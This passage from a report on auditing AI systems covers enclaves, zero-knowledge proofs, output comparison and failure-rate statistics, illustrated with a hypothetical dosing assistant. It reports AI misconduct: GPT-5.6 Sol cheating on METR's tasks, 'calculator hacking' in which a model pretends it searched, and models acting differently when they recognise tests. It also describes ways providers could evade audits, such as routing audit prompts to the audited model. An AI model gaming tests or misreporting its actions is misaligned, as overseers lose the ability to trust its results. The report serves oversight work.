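2. The developer encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts its test code and questions. Neither can read the other's files.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only an overall score. An attestation in a public log ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
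4. An enclave that serves customers checks the model against the log and shuts down if the hash is wrong. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the customer's question, the model and the audit score.

The hospital now has evidence that a hash alone doesn't provide, but it has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which in the prototype was Amazon. It also has to trust that nobody has found a way around the chip's protections, and Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks on such hardware from 2021, 2024 and 2025. The parties could run the audit on chips from several manufacturers and let each reader choose which attestation to believe, but then a flaw in any one of the chips could leak the model and the questions.

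The largest model tested was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was quantized to 4 bits per weight. It produced 1.84 tokens per second in an enclave on ordinary processors, compared with 202 for the unquantized model on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a difference of about 48 times. Moving from the GPU to ordinary processors raised the cost about 22-fold, and adding the enclave raised it a further 2.2-fold. Schnabl and colleagues expect a total overhead of perhaps five times on GPUs that support enclaves, but they did not build that version, and they noted that such GPUs could not yet be combined to run larger models.

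Quantization lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.9% to 51.4%. An enclave can attest that a small model is a quantized copy of a larger one, but not that the two behave alike. A hospital that uses the full model should therefore want an audit of that model.

Later work uses enclaves in new ways. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the method to funding decisions, where a rejected applicant or an appeals board wants the proof. The system also has to resist applicants who hide instructions to the model in their proposals. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents research on using trusted hardware to protect model weights and users' data. Song objects that enclaves limit verification to particular chips and leave out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, both designed for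 AI.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the hospital can rely on mathematics instead of a chip manufacturer. The developer's computer produces a file proving that a model with a particular hash gave a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone can check the file without seeing the weights.

It may seem impossible to check a huge calculation without repeating it, but a well-known shortcut for multiplying matrices, which is most of what a language model does, gives the idea. Suppose the developer claims that *XY* = *Z*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. The checker picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether

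> X(Yr) = Zr

This check takes roughly 3*n*² multiplications, while the standard way to compute *XY* takes *n*³. With arithmetic modulo a prime near 2 billion, a false claim has at most about a 1 in 2 billion chance of passing. Modern proof systems apply related random checks to the whole computation. The developer must commit to its numbers before learning which checks it will face, and extra randomness hides the weights.

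*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to audits. The developer proves that the model produced each answer on a test set and includes a hash of the model's weights in every proof. A reader can then count the correct answers and check that they all came from the same model. Customers can later challenge any answer they receive, and the developer must prove that it came from weights with the same hash. In this approach, which the paper calls "predict, then prove", customers get their answers without waiting for the proof.

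Proving only randomly challenged answers takes much less computation than proving every answer. If a developer swaps the model on a fraction *f* of answers, *k* random challenges catch at least one swapped answer with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*. For a swap on 1% of answers, 300 challenges give a 95% chance. This works only if the developer commits to its answers before it learns which ones the customer will challenge, and if refusing a challenge counts as failing it.

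*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach beyond test scores. In its system, ZKAudit, a developer publishes hashes of its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then send a program to run on both and receive the result with a proof. DoseHelper's auditor could use such a program to count how many test questions appear in the training data. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against tampering with the data itself.

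These methods were long too slow for large models. The language model that South and colleagues tested had only 250,000 parameters, and each single-token proof took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, another system from 2024, at 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the same computation, but it then reveals and checks only a sample of the intermediate numbers.

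In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

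FlashProve still uses roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as a standard server needs to process the same text, so proving one reply in 100 would increase total GPU time by about 70% to 95%. An auditor could afford to have a sample of replies proved, but few companies would pay to prove all of them.

A more basic limitation is that FlashProve does not prove the kind of computation that developers normally run. Commercial models use floating-point arithmetic, in which tiny rounding differences depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles at once. One such difference can change a word, and then every word after it. FlashProve proves an integer version of the model that always picks the most likely next token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer version at every position.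 An honest developer using standard software would therefore fail a strict check. FlashProve also has a looser check that accepts some less likely tokens, but it also gives a dishonest developer more room to cheat.

One solution is to give customers the integer version. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents both a proof system and a server for this. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the sequence. The proof covers every generated token, including any random choices, and the point at which the reply stops. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the original's. Integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000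 of them would reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits models with public weights, or an auditor whom the developer already trusts with the weights.

Song takes the opposite approach and leaves the developer's normal software unchanged. The developer records the computation as it runs, and a proof later checks a random sample of its steps, allowing for rounding. This guarantees only that most of the computation was correct. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and multiplies the work of proving by 6.6. Song's main benchmark took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

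Proofs of a model's computation also don't cover the software around it. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider could run the right model and feed it fabricated tool results. DoseHelper could pass every such check while reading doses from a database that someone had altered.

### Comparing outputs

The cheapest approach needs no help from the developer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a statistical one: given two sets of answers to the same prompts, could both have come from the same model? The auditor collects one set from a trusted copy and the other from the public service, then calculates

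> D = S(trusted, trusted) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(trusted, service)

Here *S* is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. If one model wrote both sets, answers resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and *D* is close to zero. To judge whether *D* is too large to be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often the shuffled sets give a *D* at least as large.

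With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantization and hidden watermarks with a median power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It nearly always caught the substitution of an unrelated model, but caught swaps between closely related Llama models only about three times in four. It was also weak at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

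Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The largest models they tested this way had 70 billion parameters, and each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the services differed from the weights Meta had published. A difference doesn't prove fraud, since a programming error or a watermark could also cause it, but only two of the nine providers had disclosed any change that would affect the answers.

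A model with secret weights has no public copy to compare against, so the auditor should save its answers to a set of questions during the audit and compare them with the deployed system's answers later. The auditor should send the later questions from ordinary accounts and make them look like ordinary traffic. Otherwise the developer could recognize them and send them to the audited model while giving other users a different one, much as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory emissions tests and changed how the car ran.

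Passing the test is fairly weak evidence. If a hidden phrase changes DoseHelper's behavior in 1 conversation in 10,000, 25 random prompts have about a 0.25% chance of including that phrase. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on companies that resell access to well-known models, and found that what one reseller sold as GPT-5 differed from the official version. It warns that passing does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test compares only the sampled answers.

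An auditor who has the weights can make a much more precise comparison. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues compare each token a provider serves with the prediction of a trusted copy, allowing for numerical noise. A related method compares short fingerprints of the model's activations. MATS, a research training program, reports that this method detects 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from two tokens. *TOPLOC*, which also uses activations, detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its experiments and needs only 258 bytes of storage for 32 tokens.

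These methods need far less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, but Song notes that the checker needs the weights, the full text of the conversation and the random seed used to choose the words. A hospital will never have all three, but an auditor working on the developer's premises could. The auditor could then re-run a random sample of real conversations there, if the users' privacy terms allow it.

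### Proofs about training data

Some claims concern how the developer made the model. DoseHelper's developer might say, for example, that it never trained on the auditor's reference book.

An early method, *proof of learning*, repeats parts of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a developer would hand over encrypted copies of the model saved during training, with a record of the data used between them. The checker starts from one copy, trains on the listed data, and sees whether the result is close to the next copy. Repeating every stage would take as much computation as the original training, so in practice the checker has to choose a few stages. Developers may also be reluctant to reveal such detailed records.

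Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found a clue that takes less computation to check. A model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. If the developer says it used certain data just before saving a copy of the model, that copy should show the effect. The developer must also commit in advance to the random seed for the training run, so that it cannot try many seeds and keep one that hides something. In their experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack known from earlier work on proof of learning.

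Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover training, as in ZKAudit, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops proofs of training for large language models. But developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so proving a whole training run would take far more work than proving a single reply.

Proving that a developer trained on certain data is also easier than proving that it trained on nothing else. The developer could train on a secret dataset first and then produce flawless records for everything afterwards. To rule this out, a checker would have to follow the whole chain of saved copies of the model back to the random numbers from which training began, and nobody has demonstrated this for a leading model.

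### Hiding the test from the developer

When an auditor sends secret questions through a developer's ordinary service, the developer receives a copy of them and could train its next model on it. A contract can forbid this, but the auditor would have trouble detecting a breach.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that many proposals for secure audits protect only the model's owner. One prominent design lets auditors run many kinds of analysis on a private model, but only after the owner has read and approved all their code. Others keep the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can see the auditor's questions. Mutual privacy requires that the auditor cannot copy the model and the developer cannot read the test.

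OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for research on private data, has tried two arrangements with real organizations. Beers and Toner (2025) describe both in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*.

In 2023 OpenMined worked with the French video platform Dailymotion through the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. Outside researchers wanted to know whether Dailymotion's algorithm favored sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion loaded its records onto a secure server and gave the researchers made-up data for developing their code. It then reviewed their proposal and let the code run on the real records, which the researchers never saw. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. This arrangement spared both sides a long legal review, but it protected only Dailymotion,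 which knew what the researchers were looking for and could have refused to run their code.

The other trial involved Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Anthropic put a model into a secure enclave, and the institute put in biology questions. Anthropic could read the code that would put the questions to the model, but not the questions. The enclave produced certificates to show that it had run only code that both sides had approved. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

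The trial demonstrated the procedure, but not on a frontier model. It used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and questions from a public dataset, so neither side had a real secret at risk. Beers and Toner think the basic research problems are solved and that extending the procedure to larger models is mainly an engineering task. The procedure does not yet prevent a company from submitting one model for audit and deploying another, an important safeguard they leave to future versions. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol provides this safeguard by checking the hash again when the model serves customers.

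OpenMined is also working on ways for auditors to hide their code. The enclave would then have to prevent that code from copying the weights into its results. Schnabl and colleagues reduce this risk by isolating the test code and releasing only one overall score, but an auditor can learn little from that score about why the model failed.

The auditor should commit to its test as well, by publishing a hash of the questions before the audit begins. Otherwise the developer cannot tell whether the auditor dropped questions after seeing the answers.

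### Which method suits which claim

| Claim | Suitable method | What the relying party still has to trust | Largest language model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listed files have not changed since the audit | Published hash | That these files produce the answers customers get | Any size |
| The audited model earned this score on a secret test | Secure enclave | The chip's manufacturer and its defenses | 8 billion parameters |
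| This reply came from the audited model | Zero-knowledge proof | Any tools and filters outside the proof | 400 billion, in an integer version |
| A supplier serves an open model unaltered | Output comparison | That the supplier did not recognize the test questions | 70 billion |
| A secret model has not changed noticeably since the audit | Comparison with saved answers, or activation fingerprints if the auditor has the weights | That the sampled conversations are typical | 8 to 70 billion in tests on open models |
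| The developer trained the model on the data it lists | Training-data proof | That the unchecked parts of the run match the records | No leading model so far |

DoseHelper's developer could combine several of these methods. It could publish a hash and run the auditor's secret questions in an enclave. Every month, the auditor could compare a few hundred answers with the ones it had saved, and demand a zero-knowledge proof only when a reply was disputed.

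But all these methods prove at most that a computer ran a particular computation, not that the computation was a good test. South and colleagues concede that an attestation is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. If DoseHelper's auditor asked about only the 20 most common drugs, the enclave would sign the score and every proof would be valid, but the hospital would know almost nothing about how DoseHelper handles the other 480.

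## Checking how often the system fails

DoseHelper's developer claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its answers give a wrong dose. An auditor cannot ask every question a nurse might type, so it tests a sample and calculates how high the true error rate could still be. The calculation takes one line if the questions are a random sample of real ones and the answers are independent of each other. Many real tests don't meet both conditions, so the auditor has to work out how much weaker the evidence is.

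### Planning the test

The auditor should finish the first four of these steps before seeing any results:

1. Define a failure and the unit of counting.
2. Define the population of uses. The wording of DoseHelper's claim already settles these first two steps.
3. Draw test cases from that population at random, and keep them from the developer. De-identified questions from a trial at the hospital would be ideal.
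4. Fix the scoring rule, the number of trials and the pass mark.
5. Run every case on the version the developer has committed to, and keep all the transcripts, including those of crashed runs.
6. Report the number of failures, the number of trials and a confidence interval.

A vague unit can make a result impossible to use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This implies a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users need that per-response rate because they get one response to a prompt, not five.

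The population should include foreseeable misuse if the claim covers it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The test should also cover the whole product, because DoseHelper could have an excellent model and still give a wrong dose if there is a mistake in the drug database. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% examined the full system.

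Statistics cannot settle the pass mark, because it is a value judgment. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recommends setting it publicly and in advance, as aviation does with its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The required sample size can then be calculated. Registering the test in advance also prevents a developer from repeating it until the system passes by chance. Suppose DoseHelper's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, and its developer quietly repeated a test of 2,995 questions, using new questions each time. The developer would have a better than even chance of getting at least one perfect result within 14 attempts.

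### What a clean record supports

The earlier figure of about 3,000 questions for a rate of 1 in 1,000 is one case of a general formula. Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

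The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |
| 299,572 | 0.001% |

If there are failures, the auditor can use an exact binomial interval instead. With three failures in 3,000 trials, the observed rate is 1 in 1,000, but the interval's upper limit is about 0.26%, so this result would not support DoseHelper's claim.

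Kaur compared eight widely used test sets with these requirements. The largest had 2,100 questions, too few to show that a model fails at most once in 1,000 prompts, even if it made no mistakes on the test. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. But seven of the eight sets were large enough to support a rate of 1 in 100, so they are useful for checking common failures. Comparing versions takes more data, and a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new one has halved a 1% failure rate.

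Developers often leave out the numbers needed for these calculations. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval, and recommends calling it an "observed frequency" instead of a probability. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra in "0% of cases", but the announcement doesn't give the number of trials alongside these figures. After 20 independent trials without a failure, the true rate could still be nearly 14%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported 0% may be rounded, so there may have been some failures.

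### Repeated runs are not independent trials

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so testers often run each scenario several times. Suppose a developer reports 3,000 trials without a failure, made up of 300 scenarios run 10 times each. If a scenario is easy for the model, all 10 runs will probably succeed, so the last nine add little information.

Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if repeated runs always give the same result. The earlier formula for correlated reviewers works here too, applied to the *m* runs of each scenario. At a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 trials carry the information of about 811 independent ones:

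> n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 3,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 811

The upper limit on the failure rate rises from the claimed 0.1% to about 0.37%. Kaur warns that using the smaller effective sample size in the zero-failure formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a model that represents the dependence directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, allows each scenario its own failure rate and yields a limit of about 0.23% in this example.

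The correlation can be much higher than 0.3. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, a model passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Treating the runs as independent made the confidence intervals for new problems about half as wide as they should have been. Even unlimited repetition could have narrowed the correct intervals by at most 23%. An auditor should therefore spend most of its budget on new scenarios. Two or three runs of each are enough to estimate the correlation.

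But an auditor can't estimate the correlation from a perfect record, because every run has the same result. The auditor has to take the correlation from similar tests that did produce failures, or assume the worst case, in which the 300 scenarios count as 300 trials and the limit is 1%.

DoseHelper's auditor can avoid part of this problem because the list has only 500 drugs. Suppose the auditor draws six random questions about each drug, and the claim gives every drug equal weight. Because every drug is tested, 3,000 correct answers support the claimed rate even though questions about the same drug tend to fail together. Asking 60 questions about each of 50 drugs would not support it, because the mistakes could all be in the other 450.

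Repeated grades from an AI, like repeated runs, are not independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had AI graders rate the same items ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings gave only as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The auditor should instead have pharmacists grade a sample that includes known errors, to estimate how many the AI grader misses. If it catches only 80% of wrong doses, a limit of 0.1% on the rate of wrong doses becomes 0.125%.

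### Failures too rare for testing

Testing alone cannot show that a system fails as rarely as aviation demands. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a system fails at most once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure. Kaur assumes a practical maximum of 100,000 trials. Even if all of them succeeded, the odds that a model fails once in 200,000 uses rather than once in 100,000 would less than double. To assess catastrophic failures this rare, the auditor needs evidence other than a bigger test set.

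One option is to prove that most of the system cannot fail. DoseHelper's developer could add ordinary software that compares each dose with the reference book and blocks any outside the range. Suppose the auditor verifies that this works for 99% of answers, and that the remaining 1% have wording the software cannot read. If 2,995 random answers from that 1% contain no wrong dose, the overall failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Testing the whole product to the same standard would take about 300,000 trials.

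An auditor can also search for the failure deliberately. Kaur gives the invented example of a team of attackers that succeeds in 90% of its campaigns against unsafe models and 10% of those against acceptable ones. One failed campaign by this team cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. An ordinary test set would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the attackers learn from each response. The auditor also has to measure the 90% on a model known to have the fault, and few developers publish such a figure. A successful attack shows only that a failure is possible. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, OpenAI acknowledged in December that its adversarial audits do not show how often the problems they find occur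 in real use.

Auditors can also extrapolate from test queries to the far larger number a system will receive in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the harmful output, then bases its forecast on the riskiest ones. The forecast depends on the test queries resembling future ones and including some risky enough to reveal the trend.

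For tasks with several steps, the auditor has to know what happens after a failed attempt. Evaluators sometimes divide a dangerous task into milestones and start an AI agent at each one, because the agent would almost never complete the whole task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four milestones and an agent that fails all ten attempts at each. They calculate, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. The calculation assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than in the test, which the auditor cannot confirm from the test alone.

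### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

As the earlier example of defining failure showed, METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied enormously with the scoring of cheating. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first choose suitable software and settings on a small set of development tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people review them. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to *t*, the time a human expert needs:

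> P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

The fitted numbers *a* and *b* determine the height and steepness of the curve. The chance of success is one half when *a* = *b* ln *t*, so the time horizon is e^(*a*/*b*).

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
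| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not call any of these a robust measurement. The results depended heavily on which runs its reviewers identified as cheating, and METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same basic setup. METR also believes the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

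The test set was also too easy. METR (2026) had expanded it to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. If Sol's cheating counts as success, the model rarely fails even on the longest tasks, so the estimated task length at which it would succeed half the time is far longer than any task in the set.

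METR calculates its intervals by resampling groups of related tasks, individual tasks and runs, which accounts for the dependence between repeated runs. But the intervals do not cover the choice of scoring rule or mistakes in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting an error in its curve fitting reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solved more of the tasks.

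The best scoring rule depends on the claim. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. A regulator who wants to know the most a model could do has a harder choice, because a run in which the model stole the answer doesn't show whether it could have found it honestly. Fixing the rule in advance prevents anyone from choosing the most convenient result, but the auditor should also publish results under other reasonable rules, as METR did. The choice can change a model's rank as well as its score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that a score of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would be almost seven working weeks.

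METR still concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. A better measurement would require longer tasks without the loopholes Sol had used. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that software and research abilities were becoming harder to measure.

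A time horizon at 50% success is also of little use to a buyer who needs reliability. METR doesn't publish one at 99% because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Why a test score can mislead

The test questions may have been in the model's training data. To check, the auditor can write new questions after training has ended and compare the model's scores on the old and new questions. It can also ask the developer to search the training data for the test questions, and reword the questions to see whether the score drops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that refused harmful requests but complied when researchers put the same requests in the past tense. DoseHelper's auditor could similarly ask for a dose by brand name, with a spelling mistake, or in different units.

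Weak *elicitation* means the tester did not get the model's best performance. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software adapted to its provider and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. To test for a dangerous ability, the auditor should use the strongest setup available. The auditor can ask for the developer's best score and the exact tools, prompts and computing budget behind it, then reproduce that score before trying anything new. To measure DoseHelper's error rate, the auditor should use the same setup as the nurses, because a better one would make the product look more accurate than it is.

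Good elicitation takes time. Under the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, but NPR reports that SecureBio got four to test Astra before release. Even with enough time, a test gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. In December GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, and Britain's AI Security Institute still described the result as the model's minimum capability (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). The success rate on that network is probably at least 78%, by the same formula as for a clean record, but the 12 attempts are weak evidence about other networks.

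Test questions may also differ from real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. This doesn't show that the test prompts differ from real attacks, since the queries came mostly from ordinary users. The auditor can ask for a random sample of de-identified conversations and compare their subjects, languages and length with those of the test. Length matters because, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warns that a model may handle a first message well but respond badly after several more.

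A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, so the auditor can ask how often the model mentions being tested in evaluations and how often it does so in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison.

### Re-running the developer's tests

An auditor without time to build a full set of tests can check the developer's instead. It should pick tests at random from a complete list that includes those the developer ran but did not publish. It can then re-grade the saved transcripts to check the scoring, and rerun the tests to check that the audited version produces similar results.

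If the developer scored 5% of the transcripts incorrectly, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one scoring error. But a small sample isn't enough to check a claim of a very low failure rate. Suppose DoseHelper's developer reports 3,000 correct answers, but three were wrong. Those three would be enough to disprove the claim, and the auditor would have to re-grade about 1,900 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Software can easily compare doses with a book, so the auditor should re-grade all 3,000.

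An auditor who repeats a test may get a different result even if the developer reported its own honestly. When METR replaced its testing software, it ran five models on both the old and the new version, and two of them did significantly better on the old one. The auditor should therefore decide in advance how large a difference it will accept. If the developer reports failures in 2% of 5,000 trials and the auditor finds them in 5% of a random 500, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The auditor should then compare settings and model versions before it suspects the developer of dishonesty.

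### How well tests predict real use

OpenAI has compared its forecasts of model misbehavior with what happened after release. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model. They used about 1.3 million conversations in all, from four releases.

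Simulated conversations predicted changes in the frequency of forbidden content better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulated conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is little better than chance. Most of the simulation's predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

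But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, and OpenAI may be able to fix them. A simulation of 1 million conversations would also probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

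Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how AI agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models acted safely less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. An auditor therefore can't treat test scores as cautious estimates or adjust them all in the same direction.

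Outside auditors can run the simulation on public data. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted the better of two models 64% of the time. Public data is useful when a developer refuses to share its logs, but the larger error is a good reason to request them.

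DoseHelper's auditor should leave a margin for such errors. If the rate in real use could be five times the rate in the test, the test has to support a rate of 1 in 5,000, which takes 14,977 independent trials without a failure. The factor of five comes from OpenAI's chatbots and may be wrong for a medical product, so the auditor should also grade a random sample of real answers after release. If the real failure rate turns out to be above 1 in 1,000, the developer should withdraw the claim without waiting for it to expire.

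## Checking how the system was built, tested and released

DoseHelper's developer made a procedural claim that since January 1 every version that reached customers had first passed the listed tests, with two exceptions. To check this, the auditor has to find out what people did at the time, because a perfect score on 15,000 questions would not show that the developer had tested each version before releasing it.

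### Four kinds of evidence

An auditor can examine documents, read machine logs, interview staff and repeat some of the work. For DoseHelper, the options look like this:

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can be wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Who approved each version, and on what grounds | Staff wrote the approval afterwards, or copied out the rule instead of recording what they did | Compare the dates with the release log |
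| Machine logs | When each test ran, and on which files | Logging was off, covered only some systems, or left entries open to editing | Compare the number of entries with an outside count, such as computing bills |
| Interviews | What staff do when a deadline is close, and why two versions skipped the tests | People forget, fear for their jobs or repeat the official answer | Interview them separately, before they see the company's account |
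| Repetition | Whether a saved version passes the tests today | The tests or files have changed, and a pass today does not prove that anyone ran the test in January | Match the saved files to the hashes in the log |

Documents and logs can both miss the same problem, as they did with Anthropic's contractor chats. According to The Next Web, the setting that switched off the bioweapon filters for those chats also switched off the record of suspicious ones, so a search of that record would have found no alarms. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider the contractors' platforms. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had an AI model read every message that people had sent in the raw transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning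 misuse. An auditor repeating this work should also read a random sample of the conversations the model did not flag, to estimate how much it missed.

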